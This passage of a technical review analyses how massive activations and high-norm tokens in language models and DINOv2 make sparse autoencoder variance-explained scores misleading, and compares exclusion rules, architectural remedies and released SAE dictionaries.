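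Massive activations appear abruptly, at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-7B they then stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) confirmed most of this for LLaMA2-7B with a different criterion, counting a value as an outlier if it exceeds 1,000 times the mean magnitude. The paper found outliers in the same two dimensions, at first tokens and at tokens with little meaning, such as periods. More than 95 percent of them were at positions that also received extreme amounts of attention. The large values disappeared more gradually than they appeared, because several late layers each cancelled part of them.

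Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in six models from four families, a single input channel of one feed-forward block determines whether a token develops massive activations. When that channel's value passes a certain level, high in some models and low in others, the block's output is close to a mixture of a few fixed columns of its weight matrix. Those columns already have the shape of a massive activation, which helps explain why different high-norm tokens in one model have nearly the same vector.

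### Dimensions that are large at most positions

Outlier dimensions are a second kind of unusual activation that could produce a dominant direction. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the last layer of eight models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments and recorded one last-layer vector per fragment. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median value over all fragments was among the most extreme 1 percent of all recorded values. The models had between 4 (OPT-13B) and 38 (Qwen-14B) outlier dimensions, out of several thousand. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers, and the last layer contained no massive activations by An and colleagues' criterion.

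Outlier dimensions add little variance if their values are nearly the same at every token, and Delisle and Tan's figures for the end of the network suggest that this is often the case. The first principal component holds only 11.1 percent of the variance after the last block of Pythia-1.4B, and 6.0 percent after the final normalization in Pythia-160M. The comparison is only indirect, because Macocco and colleagues found 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of a larger model, Pythia-12B.

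The two phenomena may share dimensions in some models. Sun and colleagues (2024) found no overlap in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B, but *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes fixed dimensions in GPT2-Medium that are large at every position and most extreme at the first. The same dimension seems to have a moderately large value throughout the text and a huge one at the start. Only the huge value is likely to matter much for variance, because the smallest GPT-2, as shown below, has no dominant direction once the first position is excluded.

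### One direction, layer by layer

Delisle and Tan computed the share of activation variance along the first principal component (PC1) at the middle layer of ten models, using Wikipedia text. PC1 held 99.9 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97.0 percent in GPT-2 and 96.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In three Pythia models, it held between 93.4 and 96.4 percent. The shares were lowest in two Gemma 2 models, at 78.1 percent in the 2B version and 70.0 percent in the 9B version.

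In these models, a token's coordinate along PC1 closely tracks its vector's length. Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between the two in about 65,500 activations from Pythia-1.4B, with or without first-position tokens. PC1 also pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean activation, with a cosine of 0.949.

In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance is highest in the middle layers. It rises from 5.0 percent at the embedding to 9.8 percent after layer 0 (Delisle and Tan number the layers from zero), 21.0 percent after layer 1 and 59.4 percent after layer 2. From layer 3 to layer 6 it stays between 92.4 and 93.3 percent. It then falls gradually to 78.1 percent at layer 9, drops to 45.4 percent at layer 10 and rises to 64.0 percent at layer 11, the last. The second principal component never holds more than 8 percent.

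Sun and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for massive activations, with an early onset, a plateau and a late decline. The rise at the last layer does not fit this pattern, and the layer figures alone don't show whether it comes from high-norm tokens or from a dimension that varies across the whole text. Delisle and Tan also ran the same text through three untrained copies of the model with random weights. In these copies, PC1 held between 3.7 and 5.0 percent of the variance at every layer, so the dominant direction comes from training and not from the architecture or the text alone.

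The share follows a similar pattern in larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93.8 percent at layer 3, 93.0 percent at layer 12 and 11.1 percent at layer 23, the last. In Qwen3-8B-Base, it was 99.7 percent at layer 7, 99.1 percent at layer 18 and still 75.0 percent at layer 30. SAEs on middle layers, which researchers often prefer, are therefore much more exposed to the problem than SAEs on the last layer.

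### What excluding tokens does to the PC1 share

To find which tokens are responsible for a large PC1 share, Delisle and Tan dropped tokens and refitted PC1 to the rest. They dropped the first position of each sequence, then all special tokens as well. For two models, they repeated the measurement without the BOS token that the tokenizer normally adds. The table gives the PC1 share in percent for sequences of at most 128 tokens.

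| Model | BOS added | All tokens | First position dropped | Special tokens dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-160M | no | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | no | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | no | 99.87 | 99.68 | 99.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
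| Gemma-2-2B | no | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, the first position accounts for nearly all of the effect. Without that position, the PC1 share is about as small as in an untrained Pythia model. The GPT-2 result agrees with the survey by Sun and colleagues (2024), which found massive activations in that family only at the first token.

These two models also allow a test of the algebra. If all high-norm tokens have the same vector and the ordinary tokens barely vary along PC1, the lower bound on the PC1 share is nearly exact and can be rearranged to

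$$\frac{w_1}{1 - w_1} \approx r\,p,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of high-norm tokens and $r$ is their squared distance from the ordinary mean, divided by the ordinary variance. Delisle and Tan's token counts imply 128 sequences, because adding BOS to Llama's input under a more generous limit of 512 tokens added exactly 128 tokens. GPT-2's sequences were therefore about 77 tokens long on average. A PC1 share of 96.7 percent then gives $r \approx 2{,}200$, so the first token is about 47 times as far from the ordinary mean as a typical ordinary token. Llama-3.1-8B gives almost the same figure.

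Raising the limit to 512 tokens lengthened GPT-2's average sequence only to about 100 tokens, since most Wikipedia entries are short. The formula predicts that the share falls to 95.7 percent, and Delisle and Tan measured 95.6 percent. The prediction for Llama-3.1-8B is also correct to about a tenth of a percentage point. The weight of the first tokens in the average depends on the mean length of the actual sequences, so the nominal context length can be a poor guide to it.

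#### Models with high-norm tokens elsewhere

Dropping the first position barely changes the PC1 share in the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but that position can still hold many of the high-norm tokens, because a PC1 share close to 100 percent changes little even when the number of these tokens changes a lot. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share falls only from 99.87 to 99.68 percent, while the ratio $w_1/(1-w_1)$ falls from about 770 to about 310. If all high-norm tokens are equally far from the other tokens, about 60 percent of them were at the first position and 40 percent elsewhere. By the same calculation, half were elsewhere in Pythia-1.4B and about 60 percent in Pythia-160M.

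First positions are about 1.3 percent of all tokens in these runs, so the calculation implies that high-norm tokens make up about 2.1 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.6 percent in Pythia-1.4B. A separate count using Delisle and Tan's norm cutoffs gives similar shares of 1.9 and 2.9 percent.

Comparing sequence lengths narrows down which tokens the remaining high-norm tokens could be, which the PC1 shares alone do not show. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan also cut continuous text into equal pieces. With the first positions excluded, the PC1 share was 80.0 percent for pieces of 128 tokens and 55.0 percent for pieces of 512. If every period or newline were a high-norm token, the number of them would grow in proportion to the length of the piece, and the share would stay about the same. Instead, $w_1/(1-w_1)$ fell by a factor of 3.3 when the pieces became four times as long, so the number of remaining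 high-norm tokens per piece is nearly fixed. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues (2024) that only the first strong delimiter has massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Llama-3.1-8B switches between the two patterns depending on BOS. With BOS, the first position accounts for everything. Without it, the first word and other tokens become high-norm, and the share is still 91.3 percent after the first position is excluded. BOS evidently attracts massive activations that would otherwise appear in several places, as it partly does in Mixtral. Turning BOS off to avoid the problem would make it harder to remove in this model.

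#### The case of Gemma

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the PC1 share without BOS is only 8.8 percent with all tokens included, so an ordinary word at the first position does not become a high-norm token that dominates the variance. Gemma-2-2B therefore seems to be an exception to the rule of Sun and colleagues (2026) that the first position produces massive activations whatever token is there. Its large activations seem to depend on the BOS token itself.

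With BOS, dropping the first position lowers Gemma's share only from 76.5 to 66.7 percent, probably because of padding, the filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length. Delisle and Tan's rule drops position zero of the padded array. If the padding precedes the text, that position holds BOS only in sequences that fill the whole window. Adding BOS lengthened 78 of the 128 sequences, so the other 50 must already have been at the limit. Removing BOS from those 50 alone should reduce the share to 66.6 percent, almost exactly the measured value. With the limit at 512 tokens, the share was 70.79 percent both before and after the exclusion, as if the rule had dropped nothing.

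This remains an inference, and Delisle and Tan describe padding after the text for their SAE training data. If the inference is correct, Gemma's large activations are at the first real token. A position rule that skips padding would remove them, but the usual practice of dropping the first column of an activation array would not.

Dropping special tokens is not always enough for Gemma models. Delisle and Tan scored released SAEs without start, end or padding tokens. PC1's share of the variance is at least $1 - 1/R$, where $R$ is the ratio of content FVU to total FVU. In Gemma-2-9B this lower limit is about 4 percent at layer 9 and 5 percent at layer 35, but 36 percent at layer 21, so some other token or dimension must still dominate there.

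#### Which rule works for which model

Dropping the first real token is enough for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with BOS. Based on the positions Sun and colleagues report, it should also work for LLaMA2-13B and MPT. Dropping special tokens works for Llama-3.1-8B with BOS and removes most of the effect in Gemma-2-2B. It changes nothing for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B under their default settings, because their tokenizers add no special token at the start.

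For Pythia, Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, neither rule finds all the high-norm tokens, so a researcher needs a norm cutoff. Delisle and Tan tested cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens and reduced the PC1 share from above 99 percent to below 3 percent. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 reduced the share from 75 to 8 percent, while a cutoff of 20 removed nothing. The large activations were still present at that layer but were less extreme relative to the other tokens. A multiple that works in the middle of a network may be too high near its end.

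### Designs that reduce massive activations

If models did not develop massive activations, none of these exclusions would be necessary. The explicit bias terms that Sun and colleagues (2024) added to attention prevented them in a small GPT-2 model trained on about 2 billion tokens. Every attention head received a learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and a learned value $\mathbf{v}'$ that belong to no token:

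$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ \mathbf{v}'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

A head with nothing to retrieve can put its weight on $\mathbf{k}'$, which adds only the fixed vector $\mathbf{v}'$ to the current position. Most attention did go to $\mathbf{k}'$, and the change did not increase prediction loss. Massive activations persisted in less complete versions, where Sun and colleagues put a learned sink token before the text, added only a constant value vector to each head's output, or fixed both $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ at zero.

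The version with zeros is equivalent to adding 1 to the softmax denominator, so the attention weights can sum to less than one. Kaul and colleagues tried this change, which they call softmax-1, in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The first token's share of attention fell from 46 to 4 percent, but the large activations remained. They attribute those activations to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. It was 140 in a model trained with the common optimizer Adam and about 3 in one trained with plain gradient descent, which learned more slowly and predicted less well. Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies Adam's update in a rotated coordinate system so that it doesn't treat any single dimension differently from the others. Combined with softmax-1,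 it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without a loss in performance.

These two explanations are hard to reconcile fully. Sun and colleagues removed massive activations by changing attention alone, whereas Kaul and colleagues hold that attention sinks and large activations need separate remedies. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis at each position, which also reflects outlier dimensions, while Sun and colleagues looked only at the most extreme values. An and colleagues support the attention-based explanation, tracing the outliers to the softmax, and report that models designed to avoid outliers converge faster.

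Two other changes to attention are gating and QK-normalization, which rescales the vectors that attention compares. Vemula cites earlier evidence that either can make massive activations smaller with little or no harm to language modeling. In Vemula's own test at 290 million parameters, QK-normalization lowered the ratio between the most prominent dimension and the median dimension from 28.3 to 6.8. But the ratio uses each dimension's average magnitude over all tokens, so it is more sensitive to outlier dimensions than to a huge value at one token. QK-normalization does not appear to solve the problem, because Qwen3 models use it and the PC1 share in Qwen3-8B-Base is still above 99 percent at two of the three layers that Delisle and Tan measured.

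### Released models from 2025

Massive activations still occur in some recent models. Besides Qwen3-8B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports them in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token. For Gemma-3-1B, also from 2025, the FVU ratios of released SAEs imply that PC1 accounts for at least 53 percent of the variance at layer 7 and 54 percent at layer 13, even without special tokens. These shares are lower than in Qwen3, but dropping BOS is not enough at these layers.

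The training experiments used models built for the purpose, so they support only predictions about released models with a learned sink term or gated attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number to each head's softmax denominator but no value vector. This is closer to softmax-1, which left massive activations in place, than to the pair $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$, which removed them. Such models may therefore have weak attention sinks on real tokens and still have massive activations. In models with gated attention, the largest activations are likely to be smaller. Because these are predictions, anyone training an SAE on either kind of model should first plot the token norms at the chosen layer.

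## The same dictionary scored with and without the large activations

A large PC1 share does not by itself make a published score misleading, because the score also depends on how well the SAE rebuilds the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan measured both. They trained TopK SAEs on all tokens, including the high-norm ones, and scored each dictionary in several ways. As in the GPT-2 set-up described earlier, the SAEs had 64 active features per token and four times as many features as the activation has entries, and paragraphs were cut at 128 tokens. They trained three or five SAEs for each model, using a different random seed each time to set the starting weights and the order of the data.

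### Total and content error in nine models

The main comparison uses 200,000 tokens of WikiText test text. The table lists the models from the lowest total FVU to the highest.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.850% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.738% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
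| Pythia-1.4B | 96.206% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.096% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.501% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.918% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.575% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.286% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The last column follows the understatement factor $1/(1-w_1)$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the factor is 1/0.03262, or 30.7, and the measured ratio is 30.6, so the SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly.

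Total FVU differs by a factor of 180 between the best and worst models, and content FVU by a factor of three. Qwen-2.5-7B ranks best on total FVU and worst on content FVU. Within the Pythia family, content FVU rises steadily with model size, from 0.113 at 70 million parameters to 0.284 at 6.9 billion. This is expected, because 64 active features have to describe vectors of 512 entries in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. Total FVU doesn't show this trend, since it falls up to 1.4 billion parameters and then rises. Chance differences between training runs are far too small to explain these results. The standard deviation of content FVU across seeds was 0.0003 in GPT-2 and, on a smaller test sample, 0.008 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

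A score near 100 percent is less impressive when a trivial baseline scores almost as high. In Qwen-2.5-7B, storing only the mean activation and each token's coordinate along PC1 would explain 99.89 percent of the variance, compared with 99.96 percent for the SAE. Delisle and Tan also tested principal component analysis with PC1 and the next 64 components, using the same 65 directions for every token. It left 59 percent of the content variance in Qwen-2.5-7B unexplained, about twice as much as the SAE on the same activations. By the identity for total FVU, it would still explain about 99.93 percent of the total variance.

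One of their GPT-2 control experiments accidentally produced an even clearer case. It penalized the size of the feature coefficients, and the dictionaries collapsed. In the median run, tokens had an average of 0.05 active features, and content FVU was 1.004, slightly worse than returning the mean activation. Yet total FVU was 0.046, which would usually be reported as 95.4 percent of variance explained. An average of 0.05 would result if about four features fired on the first token of each text and none fired elsewhere, so the collapsed dictionaries probably reconstructed only the sinks.

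The same experiment shows that real improvements are hard to see in the variance explained. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered content FVU from 0.183 to 0.113, a 38 percent drop. Total FVU fell by the same proportion, as the algebra predicts when errors along PC1 are negligible, but variance explained rose only from 99.2 to 99.5 percent.

### Removing tokens instead of a direction

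Content FVU removes a direction from every token, but the more common remedy is to drop some tokens entirely. For four models, Delisle and Tan dropped every token whose distance from the training mean exceeded ten times the median distance, and rescored the same SAEs on the rest. Only about 4,500 tokens per model remained, from 64 sequences, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

| Model | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, high-norm tokens dropped | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, high-norm tokens dropped |
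|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.129 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.0135 | 0.323 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 0.174 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Dropping the high-norm tokens multiplies GPT-2's total FVU by 22 and Qwen's by 34. Qwen's new total, 0.0135, is still one-twentieth of the content FVU on the same tokens. At first sight, this suggests that ordinary tokens in Qwen also vary mostly along PC1, and that high-norm tokens are only part of the problem.

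The reference point is a better explanation. Delisle and Tan define FVU by distances from the mean of the training activations, which includes the sinks. As the algebra showed, the sinks shift this mean and so add $p^2\Delta^2$ to the squared distance of every remaining token, which improves the score even after the sinks are excluded.

The size of this effect is predictable from the scores on all tokens. Since $p\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ is about $w_1/(1-w_1)$, the part of the remaining tokens' squared distance that lies along PC1 should be

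$$\frac{p^2\Delta^2}{\sigma^2 + p^2\Delta^2} \approx \frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = p\,\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}.$$

The rescored SAEs give a separate lower bound on the same share, equal to one minus the ratio of total FVU to content FVU after the exclusion.

| Model | High-norm tokens, $p$ | Predicted share along PC1 | Share implied by the rescored SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.40% | 30% | 31% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.87% | 42% | 44% |
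| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.88% | 94% | 95% |

This agreement leaves little for variation among the ordinary tokens to explain. If the mean were computed from the remaining tokens alone, total FVU would be roughly 0.135 in GPT-2, 0.22 in Pythia-1.4B and between 0.24 and 0.28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, all close to the content scores. Results from Qwen3-8B-Base support this reading. For that model, Delisle and Tan also dropped the high-norm tokens from the data used to compute the mean, and total and content FVU then differed by only about 3 percent at layers 7 and 18. The figure of 0.0135 in Qwen therefore reflects the distortion that remains when an evaluator drops the high-norm tokens but keeps a mean computed with them included, and it is a poor measure of how well the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens.

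Even with the correct mean, the two remedies would give different scores, because content FVU still includes the sinks' errors outside PC1 and excludes what ordinary tokens encode along PC1. This hardly matters in GPT-2, where content FVU is nearly the same with and without the high-norm tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU falls from 0.323 to 0.278 when those tokens are removed, so the SAE makes substantial errors on them outside PC1.

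### Where the remaining error sits

For three models, Delisle and Tan measured the squared error outside PC1 separately for high-norm and ordinary tokens. They also counted how many active features point partly along PC1, meaning that their squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01.

| Model and tokens | Share of tokens | Mean squared error outside PC1 | Active features partly along PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
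| GPT-2, high-norm | 1.40% | 247 | 63.1 |
| GPT-2, ordinary | 98.60% | 576 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B, high-norm | 2.87% | 159 | 62.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary | 97.13% | 385 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, high-norm | 1.88% | 21,004 | 63.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | 98.12% | 1,167 | 26.9 |

Each group's contribution to the average error is its own error multiplied by its share of tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, high-norm tokens contribute 0.0188 × 21,004, or about 395, and ordinary tokens contribute 0.9812 × 1,167, or about 1,145. High-norm tokens therefore account for 395/1,540, or 26 percent, of the error outside PC1. Their share is 0.6 percent in GPT-2 and 1.2 percent in Pythia-1.4B, so content FVU is close to a score for ordinary tokens in those two models but not in Qwen.

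The SAE's squared error outside PC1 is 18 times as large on Qwen's high-norm tokens as on ordinary ones, but the error is far smaller relative to a token's distance from the ordinary center. Dividing the average error of 1,540 by the content FVU of 0.330 gives a content variance of about 4,670 per token, and the PC1 share then implies a total variance of about 4.2 million. If the high-norm tokens account for nearly all of it, they lie about 15,000 units from the ordinary tokens. That distance is plausible because the two largest activations that Raman and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B already give a vector length of about 10,700. The squared error of 21,004 on a high-norm token corresponds to a length of 145, or 1 percent of the distance. On an ordinary token, the error has a length of about 34, roughly half the token's typical distance from the ordinary center.

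To reach that accuracy on high-norm tokens, the dictionary uses nearly all of its active features on one direction, PC1. About 63 of the 64 point partly along it, although a single aligned feature would be enough to reproduce it. Ordinary tokens use only one to three such features in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen.

The displaced mean may also explain Qwen's 27. With 1.88 percent of tokens 15,000 units away, the mean lies about 280 units from the center of the ordinary tokens, or about four times their typical spread. The encoder subtracts this mean, which gives every ordinary token a large negative coordinate along PC1 that the dictionary must rebuild. To absorb this coordinate, the learned offset $\mathbf{b}$ would need to move much more than six units in the few entries that massive activations occupy. But the Adam optimizer changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate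 in each step, so 20,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003 can move each entry only about six units. No one has tested this explanation, but it suggests that high-norm tokens can use up features on ordinary tokens too.

### Do short texts exaggerate the effect?

Language models usually read texts much longer than 128 tokens, and longer texts dilute the sinks, so the evaluation set-up might explain most of the distortion. Delisle and Tan tested this with an SAE they did not train, a released dictionary for layer 6 of Pythia-160M with 32,768 features, 32 of them active. They scored it on about 100,000 tokens at each of three text lengths.

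| Tokens per text | PC1 share | Sinks' share in the worked example | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 87.5% | 0.024 | 0.194 | 8.1 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 64% | 0.063 | 0.189 | 3.0 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 31% | 0.119 | 0.178 | 1.5 |

The same dictionary explains 97.6 percent of the variance in short texts and 88.1 percent in long ones. Content FVU is slightly lower in the long texts, so the drop in explained variance does not reflect worse reconstruction of the text.

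This comparison also rules out the greater difficulty of later positions as the cause of the rise in total FVU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that activations at later positions are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that they contain more features. *Gemma Scope* also found higher losses at later positions, but only for some kinds of activation. The loss of SAEs on feed-forward outputs peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. If harder positions had caused the rise in the Pythia scores, content FVU should have risen with text length too.

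The PC1 shares are close to those in the worked example. If the number of high-norm tokens per text is fixed, the text length multiplied by $w_1/(1-w_1)$ should be constant. For Pythia-160M, it comes to 905, 1,022 and 1,011 at the three lengths, close to the 900 assumed in the worked example. But the earlier estimate that 60 percent of the model's high-norm tokens lie outside the first position implies about 2.5 of them per text, so each would be only about 20 times as far from the ordinary mean as a typical ordinary token, not 30 times as in the worked example.

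Dropping the first position therefore only partly corrects the score for this SAE. It raises total FVU from 0.024 to 0.040 at 128 tokens and from 0.063 to 0.086 at 512, while content FVU stays near 0.2 at both lengths. Delisle and Tan joined documents with end-of-sequence markers in the longest texts, and leaving those markers out raised total FVU only from 0.119 to 0.122.

Longer texts would not remove the distortion for every model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1/(1-w_1)$ was about 770 on short texts averaging 79 tokens. If the number of high-norm tokens per text stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 30 at 2,049 tokens. PC1 would still hold 97 percent of the variance, and total FVU would understate the content error by a factor of about 30. This extrapolation underestimates the ratio if longer texts contain more high-norm tokens.

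Total FVU can shift noticeably even within one corpus and one length limit. In the GPT-2 experiment that included the collapsed dictionaries, the normally trained SAEs had a median total FVU of 0.0068 and a content FVU of 0.149, compared with 0.0044 and 0.141 in the main comparison. Total FVU was more than 50 percent higher, while content FVU was 6 percent higher. The two experiments used different test texts and slightly different training settings. A published total FVU is hard to interpret without the actual text lengths and the PC1 share.

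### The same gap in a vision transformer

High-norm tokens also occur in image transformers such as DINOv2, which divides each picture into patches and keeps one activation vector per patch. Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that these models turn some background patches into high-norm tokens and use them for internal computation. They proposed adding registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image, where the model can store intermediate results instead. Jiang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar effect without retraining by identifying the neurons that produce the high-norm patches and moving those neurons' output to an added register.

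Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on patch activations after layer 8 of DINOv2-base, using 512 images for training and 128 for testing. The SAEs have 6,144 features, with an average of 32 active per patch. The scores cover only image patches, not registers.

| Version of DINOv2-base | PC1 share | Largest norm ÷ median norm | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
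| Register added, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Four registers from training onward | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |

In the standard model, content FVU is 26 times total FVU. With registers that absorb nearly all of the large activations, the gap shrinks to 3 percent. Redirecting two neurons gives the cleanest comparison, because total FVU rises more than sixfold while content FVU barely changes. In the last two rows, content FVU is about a quarter higher than in the standard model. The high-norm patches may have contributed some variance outside PC1 that was easy to reconstruct, or the changes to the model may have made the other patches harder to reconstruct.

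By total FVU, the SAE for the standard model explains 98.7 percent of the variance, and the SAE for the model trained with registers explains 57.2 percent. Most of this difference comes from the disappearance of a few patches that were easy to score well on, so it is not good evidence that registers ruin the SAE. The experiment covers one vision model and a small set of images, but unlike the language-model comparisons above, it changes the large activations directly.

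### Older scores and an independent check

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported the pattern in GPT-2 well before the 2026 preprint. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues scored each position by its normalized error and called first positions "particularly egregiously easy to reconstruct". The norm at the first position was generally more than ten times the norm elsewhere, except in the early and final layers of GPT-2 small. They connected these norms with attention sinks. They also found that replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than the same replacement elsewhere, despite the better score.

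Other early reports gave a single percentage per layer, which makes them hard to compare with later ones. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) released twelve dictionaries with about 25,000 features each, trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The dictionary for the output of block 6, the same activations that Delisle and Tan use, explained 93.1 percent of the variance with an average of 57 active features. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explain 99.6 percent with 64 active features, although they have an eighth as many features and were trained on a sixtieth as many tokens.

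Much of this difference must come from how the two groups computed the score. The earlier estimate for GPT-2's first token implies that PC1 holds about 94.5 percent of the variance in texts of 128 tokens, so even an SAE that rebuilt only PC1 would get a pooled score above 93.1 percent on such texts. Bloom's figure would make sense if it averaged ratios computed token by token, which gives the first position no more weight than any other, or if the dictionary rebuilt the first position poorly. A reader who rescored two of the dictionaries commented that Bloom had not subtracted the mean when computing the variance, but Bloom got very similar results after subtracting it.

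Cagnetta and Acevedo independently checked newer models, and their most striking case goes in the opposite direction. They scored existing SAEs on 300 samples from each of several text collections. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, the few tokens that they exclude for their extreme norms accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. These SAEs reconstruct the high-norm tokens badly, so a score over all tokens would make the dictionaries look much worse than they are on ordinary text. From the middle of the network on, a sample sometimes had a second such token after the first position. This was usually a digit in The Pile, a large mixed text collection, and the first content word after a short opening token in WikiText.

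In every other model Cagnetta and Acevedo tested, the exclusion changed the explained fraction by less than 0.03. Delisle and Tan found a much larger effect, with variance explained falling by 9 percentage points in GPT-2, 12 in Pythia-1.4B and 13 in Gemma-2-2B when they dropped high-norm tokens. Both results can be correct, because Cagnetta and Acevedo use an uncentered score, which gives credit for the mean activation and so can stay high after the exclusion. Their samples may also contain a smaller share of high-norm tokens than short Wikipedia paragraphs do.

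## Released dictionaries: what they leave out and how their scores change

The dictionaries that reconstruct Qwen3-8B's high-norm tokens so badly come from a public release. Anyone who downloads a dictionary inherits earlier decisions about BOS, other special tokens and extreme norms. These decisions vary between releases, and that variation can affect a published score more than the quality of the dictionary does.

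### What the releases leave out

OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, which Gao and colleagues trained for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, work on rescaled vectors. According to Delisle and Tan, the user subtracts from each activation the average of its entries, divides the result by its length, and then subtracts the decoder's offset before encoding. The division gives every token a length of one, so GPT-2's first token is no longer far larger than the others, and nobody has to decide which tokens count as extreme. The user must keep each token's average and length to convert a reconstruction back to the model's own scale.

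Google's *Gemma Scope* covers all layers and sublayers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of the 27B version. It uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature is active only if its score exceeds a threshold. The evaluation leaves out special tokens. According to Delisle and Tan, two later releases also exclude start, end and padding tokens. These are Llama Scope, which He and colleagues (2024) built for Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues (2025) built for Gemma 3. This rule needs no cutoff, because the tokenizer already identifies the special tokens, but it doesn't remove high-norm tokens that aren't special.

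*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Every layer has TopK dictionaries with 50 or 100 active features per token, trained on text from Qwen's in-house pretraining data. The team says it removed activations with extremely large norms during training to stabilize the reconstruction objective, and cites Marks and colleagues (2024) for the practice. These outliers appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of each sequence.

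The squared weighting derived above explains the concern about stability, since a token 200 times as far from the mean as another can count 40,000 times as much in the gradient. The figures below imply that distances of that order occur in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen Team did not publish the cutoff, so a user cannot tell which tokens were excluded from a given dictionary's training.

Researchers who analyze released dictionaries sometimes add their own rules for handling extreme activations. Besides the norm cutoff described earlier, Cagnetta and Acevedo clip activations when they measure correlations between positions. For each layer and text sample, they replace values below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. Clipping keeps every token but shrinks its largest entries, so it affects both massive activations and outlier dimensions. They repeated the measurement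 on Gemma 2 9B without clipping and reached the same conclusions. Qwen3-8B would have been a harder test, because its high-norm tokens affect the scores far more.

### Fifty dictionaries on the same corpus

Delisle and Tan scored 44 dictionaries from four releases, and six more from Qwen-Scope, on WikiText-103. They calibrated on 50,000 activations and scored on up to 100,000 others, all from 128-token texts. For OpenAI's dictionaries, they computed FVU on the normalized vectors. The table gives the ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which is close to one when no single direction dominates.

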